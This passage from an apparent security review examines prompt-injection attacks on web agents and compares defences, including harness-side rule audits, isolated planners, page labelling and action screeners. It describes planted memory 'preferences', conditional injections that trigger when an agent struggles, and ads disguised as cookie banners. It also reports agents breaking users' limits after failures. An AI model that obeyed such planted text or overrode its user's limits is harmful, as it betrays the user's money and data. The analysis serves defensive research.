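| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

In the paper's main comparison, which combines all pairs of sites, the highest rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini and 23.4% for GPT-5.2. Both came from tests in which the team deliberately made the browser unreliable and used a third text, with an instruction for the agent to act only when it was in difficulty.

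Zou and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. GPT-5.2's results support this, but Qwen3.5-122B completed as many tasks and almost never followed the planted text. All of the agents completed fewer than one task in five. An agent that people would pay for has to complete far more, and it could be more or less susceptible to planted text than these were.

The main tests skipped two stages of the attack. The team inserted the planted text into trajectories it had already collected, so the agent never had to find the page itself. It also placed the matching trajectory directly into the context of the later task instead of having a memory system retrieve it. The first shortcut seems to have had little effect on the results. When some of the agents browsed freely, they reached the planted page in 58% to 78% of runs, and those that reached it later followed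 the text about as often as in the main tests. The effect of the second shortcut is harder to assess. If an agent reached the page 70% of the time and the memory system retrieved the right trajectory half the time, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 would fall from 22.3% to about 8% for any one later task.

Success also required only one action, opening a link that stood for placing an order or posting a review. On a real site, either might take several steps, and the agent could stop partway.

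To find out whether resistant models had overlooked the planted text, the team asked five of the six models (all but Qwen3.5-122B) to find it in the record. Both Qwen vision models found it at least 98.9% of the time, so they must have read it and mostly declined to follow it. gpt-oss-120b found the text in only 6.7% of cases, though it had followed the same text in 14.5%. It sometimes returned an empty answer, so the test probably underestimates what it could read.

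### Does failure make an agent easier to steer?

Suppose the payment form at the shop the owner named rejects her card details three times. The agent's record now contains three failures and an unfinished order. The agent could stop and tell her, or it could keep pressing the same button, as in HORIZON's example of the failed click. It could also look for another way to finish, such as buying the pump from a different shop, even though her card rule forbids it to pay there.

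Some evidence suggests that agents are more likely to break their safety constraints when they run into difficulty. Chiang and colleagues saw agents refuse and then carry on mostly after something had gone wrong, such as a failed login. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents broke rules only when the harness pressed them to finish. Zou and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind, about what they call frustration exploitation. When they made the browser ignore 40% of clicks, reverse every scroll and scramble all typed text, the success rate of their third planted text against GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 32.5%.

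That comparison doesn't test the claim. The third text was an instruction to act only if the agent was struggling, for example because clicks had no effect. That condition was seldom true in a working browser, so an agent that followed the text exactly would usually have done nothing. Breaking the browser made the condition true. The agent could therefore have been equally willing to follow planted text in both browsers, with the rise occurring only because the condition was now met. To separate the two explanations, the team needed to run a text without that condition in both browsers, but it ran those texts only in the working one.

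The longer sessions also gave the agent more chances to act. GPT-5-mini took 7.7 steps on average in the working browser and 17.7 in the faulty one, partly because the team raised the cap from 15 steps to 37. If the chance of following the text were the same at every step, a success rate of s₁ over n₁ steps would become

s₂ = 1 − (1 − s₁)^(n₂/n₁)

over n₂ steps. For GPT-5-mini this gives 1 − 0.964^(17.7/7.7), or about 8%. The next table makes the same calculation for all six models.

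| Model | Average steps, working → faulty browser | Success in working browser (%) | Predicted from extra steps (%) | Success in faulty browser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 → 17.7 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.7 → 17.5 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.7 → 21.1 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7.9 → 15.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.1 → 12.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
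| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.6 → 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The extra steps could explain the whole rise for gpt-oss-120b, and the last two models showed hardly any rise. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate rose by more than expected from the extra steps. The condition in the text could account for the rest. GPT-5.2 followed the imitation system message 22.3% of the time in a working browser, almost as often as it followed the third text in a broken one. This is a hint that the condition does account for the rest, and it shows that GPT-5.2 didn't need to be struggling to follow the message.

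The result still matters for security, because real pages stall and buttons fail, and an attacker can write text that offers a way around the failure when it happens. GPT-5-mini explicitly identified a browser fault in only 1.1% of the faulty runs, and GPT-5.2 in only 7.4%. A harness could count failed actions itself and hand the task back to the user after a few, which would also protect the card rule when a payment form keeps failing.

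### Keeping stored memory clean

Zou and colleagues didn't systematically test defences, but they did try repeating the user's objective with every page. GPT-5.2 then followed the imitation system message slightly more often (25.2% compared with 22.3%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. This fits the AgentLAB result for task injection, in which repeating the request gave little protection against an instruction that added to the user's task without contradicting it.

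One proposal is to store short facts instead of whole pages. For the errand, the memory might keep "bought a drain pump from the second shop for $45" and discard the product description along with any instruction inside it. This should help against eTAMP, which depends on exact page text surviving. But AgentLAB includes an attack on memory systems that extract facts. Its planted text, hidden in an email, a code comment or a product description, reads like a note about the user rather than an order, and the memory system saves it as one of her preferences. When someone later makes a request the agent would normally refuse, the stored preferences make the request look routine.

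This attack succeeded 34.6% to 67.3% of the time, depending on the model. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 38.8% of cases, although no task injection had. The model may have treated the entries as coming from the user, since entries in a list of her preferences normally do. Averaged over the six models, a detector for malicious instructions lowered the success rate of task injection from 54% to 12%, but lowered that of this attack only from 51% to 38%. Repeating the user's prompt worked better, lowering the average to 32%, though the attack still succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time.

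Recording where each entry came from addresses that weakness more directly. If the memory system records that a "preference" came from a product page, the harness can avoid treating it as the user's. It could also keep text from one site out of tasks on another, which would stop the eTAMP attack from carrying over from the shop to the forum. The origin is hard to preserve when a model condenses several sources into one sentence. The harness would also have to act on the recorded origin instead of leaving that to the model. Neither AgentLAB nor the eTAMP study tested this defence.

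Patlan and colleagues recommend memory systems that guarantee the integrity of what they store, so that nobody else can change a plan or a history unnoticed. That would stop direct edits like the ones in their tests, but not eTAMP, because there the harness itself saves the planted text and the stored version accurately copies the page.

Expiring memory entries limits how many later tasks a planted text can affect. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 22.3% chance of following the same entry in each of five related tasks, it would follow it at least once in about 72% of cases. Deleting the entry after the first task would reduce this to 22.3%. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model that ignores a text once may well ignore it again. Deleting everything early would also remove useful information, such as the owner's preference for a particular parts shop. A harness that records where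 each entry came from could keep what the owner typed for months and delete web page text when the errand ends.

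## Enforcing constraints outside the model

Every click and keystroke passes through the harness on its way to the browser. The harness can therefore compare each action with the user's limits and stop any action that would break them. The argument for doing this is short:

1. A model that reads untrusted text has some chance of error at every step.
2. A check that takes no input from that text can't make the same error.
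3. The harness should therefore check the user's constraints before it runs an action.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes broke a rule that the request repeated, and attackers who could experiment got past models that resisted simple injections. The argument holds even if the risk is small, because small risks compound over a session.

The second premise is harder to satisfy. Someone has to write the constraint as a test that a program can run, but a limit such as "buy only from reputable shops" has no obvious test. The harness also has to determine what an action will do without relying on information from the page. The washing-machine owner's three limits meet these conditions to different degrees.

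| Limit | What the harness compares | What it still needs from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Card details only at the named shop | The browser's current address and the shop's address | Nothing, if the harness holds the card number and fills it in itself |
| No message without showing the draft | The outgoing text and recipient, and the draft she approved | Which button sends the message |
| At most $100 in total | The new order plus all earlier ones, and $100 | The price, and which button places the order |

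The card rule is the easiest to enforce because the address comes from the browser, and the model never has to see the card number. Chrome handles passwords similarly. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's model has no direct access to stored passwords, and the browser asks the user before it signs in with one.

### Turning a sentence into a rule the harness can run

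STAR-Guard, the defence that Shen and colleagues built against lapses in long sessions, combines reminders with a check on actions. It has four stages:

1. When a user message arrives, a language model decides whether it contains a lasting rule. If so, the model records the rule's scope (a particular data file), its trigger (deleting that file) and what it requires (a backup first). It also translates the rule into the names and arguments of the agent's tools, and ordinary code checks that these exist.
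2. When a later message starts or resumes a task, a model compares it with the stored rules. The harness adds a rule to the agent's request if both its scope and its trigger match.
3. When the agent proposes an action, code with no language model in it checks the active rules. For the backup rule, it searches the log of executed actions for a successful backup of the same file.
4. If the action matches a prohibition, the harness blocks it. If only a first step is missing, the harness carries out that step itself, checks again and then runs the action. If it can't do the step safely, it blocks the action.

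The third stage relies on the harness's log, not on the agent's account of its actions. The agent can't delete a file unless the log shows a backup of that same file, even if the agent incorrectly reports that it made one.

The next table shows the results for long histories in which the final request didn't repeat the rule. The last column adds safe and unsafe completions together to show whether the agents finished fewer tasks overall.

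| Model | Unsafe completions (%) | Safe completions (%) | All completions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 76.3 → 94.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 → 0.2 | 79.6 → 88.5 | 89.3 → 88.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9 → 0.0 | 73.6 → 84.9 | 82.5 → 84.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.7 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 85.4 | 78.6 → 85.4 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.5 → 1.2 | 76.7 → 86.6 | 86.2 → 87.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.1 → 1.9 | 47.0 → 81.2 | 78.1 → 83.1 |
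| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 10.7 | 28.5 → 17.9 |

With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and so no GHOST events, in 515 runs. If all the runs were independent, the true rate of unsafe completions could still be as high as 0.7%. But the runs repeat only 103 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the upper limit would be about 3.5%.

Shen and colleagues expected the audit to reduce the number of completed tasks, but that number fell clearly only for Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark makes it easier to keep completing tasks because the harness can do the first step in every scenario itself. The harness can't approve a draft on the washing-machine owner's behalf, so it would have to stop and wait for her.

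On Qwen3.5-4B, the audit alone lowered unsafe completions from 31.1% to 2.1%, close to the 1.9% achieved by combining it with reminders. Reminders alone lowered the rate to 4.3%. Adding them to the audit mainly raised safe completions, from 77.1% to 81.2%. The remaining 1.9% of unsafe completions was the same in all five repetitions, which would match two of the 103 scenarios failing each time. The most likely explanation is that the first two stages mishandled the rules in those scenarios, though the published figures don't confirm this.

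The guarantee depends on those two stages. Shen and colleagues write it as

Execute(â) ⟹ φᵣ(x, τ, â) = 1 for every rule r in A

Here â is the proposed action, x is the current state, τ is the log of earlier actions, A is the set of active rules that apply to the action, and φᵣ is the test for rule r. The harness runs an action only if it passes the test for every rule in A. But if the extracting model misses a rule, that rule is never in A, and the formula can hold even when the agent breaks the rule. The guarantee requires the system to detect, extract, activate and translate every rule correctly, tie it to the right target, and intercept every action, and language models do much of this work.

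SCARBench also makes the audit easier than it would be in a browser. Its agents call tools such as delete_file with a file path, so the code can identify the action and the file from the call itself. A web agent outputs click('a25'), and the code would have to check the page to find out whether clicking a25 places an order.

### A spending total kept by the harness

STAR-Guard supports prohibitions and required first steps, so the $100 limit needs an extension. The harness could keep a ledger, a running total stored outside the model's context. If S is the amount already committed and p is the price of the next order, the harness runs the order only if

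S + p ≤ 100

and it adds p to S before the click, not after the confirmation page loads. The timing matters in the earlier case of the stalled confirmation page, where the agent orders the same pump twice and then a door seal.

| Order | Total in the agent's record | Total in the ledger | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, $45 (page stalls) | $0 | $45 | Runs it |
| Pump again, $45 | $45 | $90 | Runs it |
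| Door seal, $30 | $75 | $120 | Blocks it |

The harness blocks the third order even if the model has forgotten the limit or lost track of its spending. It doesn't block the duplicate pump order, because two pumps cost less than $100. Blocking it would take a separate rule, such as one order per part.

The ledger can also block a purchase that the owner would allow. If the first order really had failed, she would have spent only $45, and the seal would bring the total to $75. The harness could remove the first $45 from the ledger after checking that the order isn't in the shop's list, which would take an extra page visit.

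The weak point is the price, which the harness reads from the page. A reviewer normally can't change a shop's checkout total, but the harness still has to find the right number and include delivery. A payment card with its own $100 limit would avoid this problem, because the card issuer counts what the shops actually charge.

### Fixing the plan before the agent sees a page

The audit in STAR-Guard stops a forbidden action after the agent has proposed it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts which actions an agent can propose. It builds on a pattern that Willison suggested in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

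*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to add temporal logic to CaMeL, describes CaMeL as two models and an interpreter. A planning model gets the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as a price. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the extracted values as variables. Because the planning model never reads the untrusted content, instructions planted there can't reach it.

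This separation gives the agent control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the idea to groups of agents, defines an agent as having this property if it can only carry out a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches runs, but can't add a new one.

For the errand, the program might read the pump's price at each of the three shops, pick the lowest, check the total against $100 and place the order. A review that tells AI assistants to message the seller has no effect if the program has no step for sending messages. A review could still cause the quarantined model to report a false price of $5, and the program would then choose the wrong shop.

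CaMeL therefore also controls where data can go, a technique called information-flow control. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and small policy functions check those tags whenever the program calls a tool. If the tag on the owner's address allows only the shop filling her order to read it, a policy can block any call that would send it to anyone else.

### Plans for screens that the planner can't see

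*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write the whole program before any model processes the screen, so the program needs branches for events such as cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. In the paper's method, NOVA, each part of the plan first calls a quarantined model to describe the screen. A second call checks that description against a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then runs the branch the planner wrote for that result.

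These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's original plans averaged 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark with ready-made tools for tasks such as email. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. Foerster and colleagues report that the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A variant that calls the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

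On OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that software can score. With the planner isolated and Claude reading the screen, the new system solved 31 of those 109 on one attempt (28.4%) and 62 in at least one of five attempts (56.9%). The paper's headline figure, that the design keeps up to 57% of performance, is the five-attempt result.

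Allowing five attempts makes sense in a benchmark that resets the computer each time. On a real shop's site, a failed attempt might already have placed an order, so the one-attempt figure is closer to what the owner would get. Even that figure may slightly overstate the loss, since the undefended agent would probably not solve all 109 tasks again on a second run.

Foerster and colleagues also report that isolation improved a small open model, UI-TARS, by up to 19%. This figure compares the isolated system's best of three attempts, 29.0%, with the model's own score of 24.4%. On one attempt, the isolated system solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software can score, while the model alone solved 60.

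Page content can still influence which branch of its plan the agent follows. Nearly every plan for the web has a step that closes cookie banners, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker had chosen. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped the attack with one type of advertisement but not with another. A second model, used to confirm the click, either missed attacks or blocked too many harmless pages.

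Open-ended browsing makes advance planning even harder. Suppose the owner doesn't know which pump fits her machine. The agent might find the answer in a manual, a parts diagram or a forum, and what it reads in one place determines where it should look next. Villa and Tan (2026) argue in *Prismata* that every web task depends on page content in this way, so CaMeL's planning can't be applied to the web unchanged. Foerster and colleagues reply, in effect, that tasks depend on page content less than they appear to, because a capable planner can predict most of what a screen will show. Their results support this for some desktop tasks. But only 46 of the 339 tasks were in Chrome, and UI-TARS with an isolated planner solved 10 of those in three attempts.

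### Sorting a page by who wrote it

Prismata lets the agent plan as it goes, but removes or disables parts of each page before the agent sees it. Villa and Tan designed it to address a problem they call web entanglement. On a shop's page, the same click action might complete a purchase, answer a review or open an advertisement. A defence has to read the page to find out which, and that means reading the attacker's text too.

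Their solution is to show the labelling models as little of the page as possible. A browser stores a page as a tree, with sections inside sections and buttons at the ends of branches. Prismata works through the tree in three steps:

1. For each button, link and form field, a model sees the user's task and only the chain of elements that leads from the top of the page to that item. It decides whether the task needs the item. A planted review elsewhere on the page can't affect this decision, because the model never sees it.
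2. A second process labels each part of the page as written by the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works downwards and fixes each label before it looks inside. A section headed "Reviews" gets the label "user" before any model reads a review, and nothing inside can get a more trusted label.
3. A policy model that sees only the task decides which kinds of author the task requires. Ordinary code then removes the rest and makes the remaining untrusted text read-only. When the agent acts, the code rejects any action on an item that the labels don't allow.

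Each item gets the lower of the two permissions from the first two steps, so an attacker has to defeat both steps. Comparing prices on the errand doesn't require reviews, so Prismata could remove the planted review altogether.

The weak case is a button inside untrusted content with no warning heading or label before it. Villa and Tan searched 5,664 archived pages for such cases, using language models to label the content. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning before them. That is 0.10% of all the pieces, but 8.7% of the interactive ones. The higher figure may matter more, because attackers can choose where to post. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should do little harm on well-built sites.

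In the main experiment, an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini browsed WebArena's replica sites, which contained malicious pop-ups. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted content or filled it in.

| Pop-up | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 29.9 → 26.6 |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9 → 2.1 | 11.2 → 24.4 |
| Claims the task is finished | 92.5 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 24.8 |
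| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 19.9 |

On average, Prismata lowered the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Pop-ups are a favourable test because tasks hardly ever need them, so the system can remove them without losing anything. Planted text inside a seller's product description would be harder to remove, since the agent has to read the description. Villa and Tan also ran a test from WASP, but the attack succeeded only once in 21 tries without Prismata and never with it, too few successes to show an effect.

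In sessions without an attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a loss of about one success in nine. Some of this loss probably comes from labels that are too strict. On 20 pages that a security expert also labelled, the most cautious model kept only 83% of the items the expert would have allowed. Prismata also raised model costs by about 47%, even with caching, and increased the total time spent on model requests to about 2.5 times the original.

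Prismata limits what the agent can interact with, but it doesn't keep track of totals or approvals. If the owner's task includes ordering parts, the agent can click "Place order" whether the total is $45 or $145. Prismata also can't stop fake reviews from influencing a task that requires the agent to read reviews, as Villa and Tan acknowledge.

### Limiting which sites an agent can combine

A simpler approach is to restrict the agent to the sites its task needs. In Chrome's design, as Parker describes it, each task has one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function that is never exposed to untrusted page content decides which sites belong in each set. If a page contains a frame from a site outside both sets, the model doesn't get the frame's content. Another check blocks any web address the model composes unless the address is already known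 to be public, since an agent can leak data by putting it in an address.

This addresses the weakness Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, where an agent carried data between sites that the browser normally keeps apart. But Chrome first shipped a simpler version, which tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

Site limits are too coarse to enforce some of the owner's rules. The agent needs to type in the search box at all three shops, so its permissions must allow typing there, and a site permission that allows typing a search term also allows typing a card number. Site limits would still keep the agent out of her bank and email, which it doesn't need for a parts order.

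Anthropic uses lists of site categories to restrict where Claude can browse. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely*, Claude can't open adult or known piracy sites and asks before it visits financial ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether in the 2025 pilot.

### Asking the user

Confirmation prompts leave the decision to the user, who knows what she meant. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide when to ask her before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker safeguard because the software must first detect that a click will buy or send something. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome's auto browse feature requires human approval for every high-stakes action. Chrome also logs each step in the tab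 and marks the agent's background visits in the browser history.

OpenAI's prompt before each new website would appear three times during the errand, once for each shop, but it would not cover the price or the wording of a message.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before every action, so the thirty-step errand would produce thirty prompts. In the default automatic mode, Claude decides when to ask.

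People pay less attention to prompts they see often. SiliconANGLE attributes this to automation bias, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner give it as one reason for doubting warnings. Neither source shows how quickly the effect sets in with web agents, but the effect is a reason to save prompts for the errand's eight safety-critical opportunities.

If a confirmation prompt reads only "Place this order?", the owner has to remember her earlier orders to notice a problem. A harness with a ledger could show her that the order would bring the total to $115, over her limit of $100. The harness should write that line itself, because a model that has misread the page would repeat its mistake in the prompt.

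### Models that screen actions

To prompt only at important moments, the harness has to recognise them. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues collected data for training models to do this. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites according to their consequences. Safe actions, such as following a link, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have small, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, are hard to undo, affect other people, or involve money or legal duties.

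The leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caught 20% before training on the data and 76% afterwards. Zheng and colleagues argue that even 95% would be too low, since one risky action in 20 would go unnoticed. If the errand's eight safety-critical actions all counted as high-risk and the misses were independent, a screener that caught 76% of high-risk actions would miss at least one in 89% of errands, and one that caught 95% would miss at least one in 34%.

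A missed action isn't always harmful, since the owner wants most orders. But a general risk label can't show whether an action breaks her particular limits. Paying $55 for a pump gets a high-risk label whether it brings her total spending to $55 or to $115.

WebGuard's models read the page to judge an action, so they don't satisfy the argument's second premise. Anthropic's automatic screening has the same weakness. It checks each action for risk and for hidden instructions, and Anthropic states that this check can use the latest screenshot. A page could therefore contain text aimed at the screening model as well as at the agent. But the screenshot also provides information the screening model needs, such as a button's label.

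Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action its agent proposes. The critic sees only data about the action and no unfiltered web content. It judges whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If it fails repeatedly, the planner can return control to the user. A separate classifier scans each page for prompt injections.

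The page can influence the critic indirectly, because the model that proposes the action has read it. A planted review might lead that model to propose messaging the seller "to reserve stock". The critic never reads the review, but the proposal it receives looks like a reasonable step towards buying a pump. Parker describes the critic as safe from direct poisoning, which doesn't rule out this indirect influence. An action can also serve the user's goal but break her spending limit, as a second order that brought the total to $115 would.

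Google has published no success rate for the critic, so outsiders can't compare the two designs. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 pilot, site restrictions, confirmations and other safeguards together lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The model and the safeguards have changed since then, and Anthropic still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero".

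### What the checks cost

Strict checks can make agents less useful, and the measured loss in usefulness depends mainly on how much of the page the defence hides. The table shows the three systems with published figures for ordinary tasks. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Defence | Harm without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed without and with it |
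|---|---|---|
| STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 | 12.4% → 0.0% unsafe completions | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| Prismata, GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% → 0.7% of attacks succeed | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Isolated planner, Claude reading the screen | Page text can't add steps to the plan | 109 tasks → 31 on one attempt |

STAR-Guard intervenes only when a rule applies and hides none of the page. Prismata hides the parts of a page that the task doesn't seem to need. The isolated planner never sees the screen. Of the three, it protects best against new instructions but reduces task completion the most.

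Prismata's defenders could answer that an attack also stops the agent from finishing its task. In the pop-up tests, the agent completed 4.5% of tasks under attack without Prismata and 23.0% with it. That is a gain of 18.5 points in attacked sessions, against a loss of 3.3 points in all the others. If q is the share of sessions with an attack, the two balance when

18.5q = 3.3(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 15%. Attacks on ordinary users are probably much rarer than that, so Prismata would usually lower the number of completed tasks. The case for it has to rest on the damage it prevents, such as a stolen password, and not on convenience.

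The trade-off is better for a user's own limits. The errand has about eight safety-critical opportunities in thirty steps, so a harness that checks only those leaves most steps unaffected. It can even reduce interruptions, because the owner has less reason to approve each order by hand if the harness enforces the $100 total and fills in the card number only at the named shop. She can then focus on the messages.
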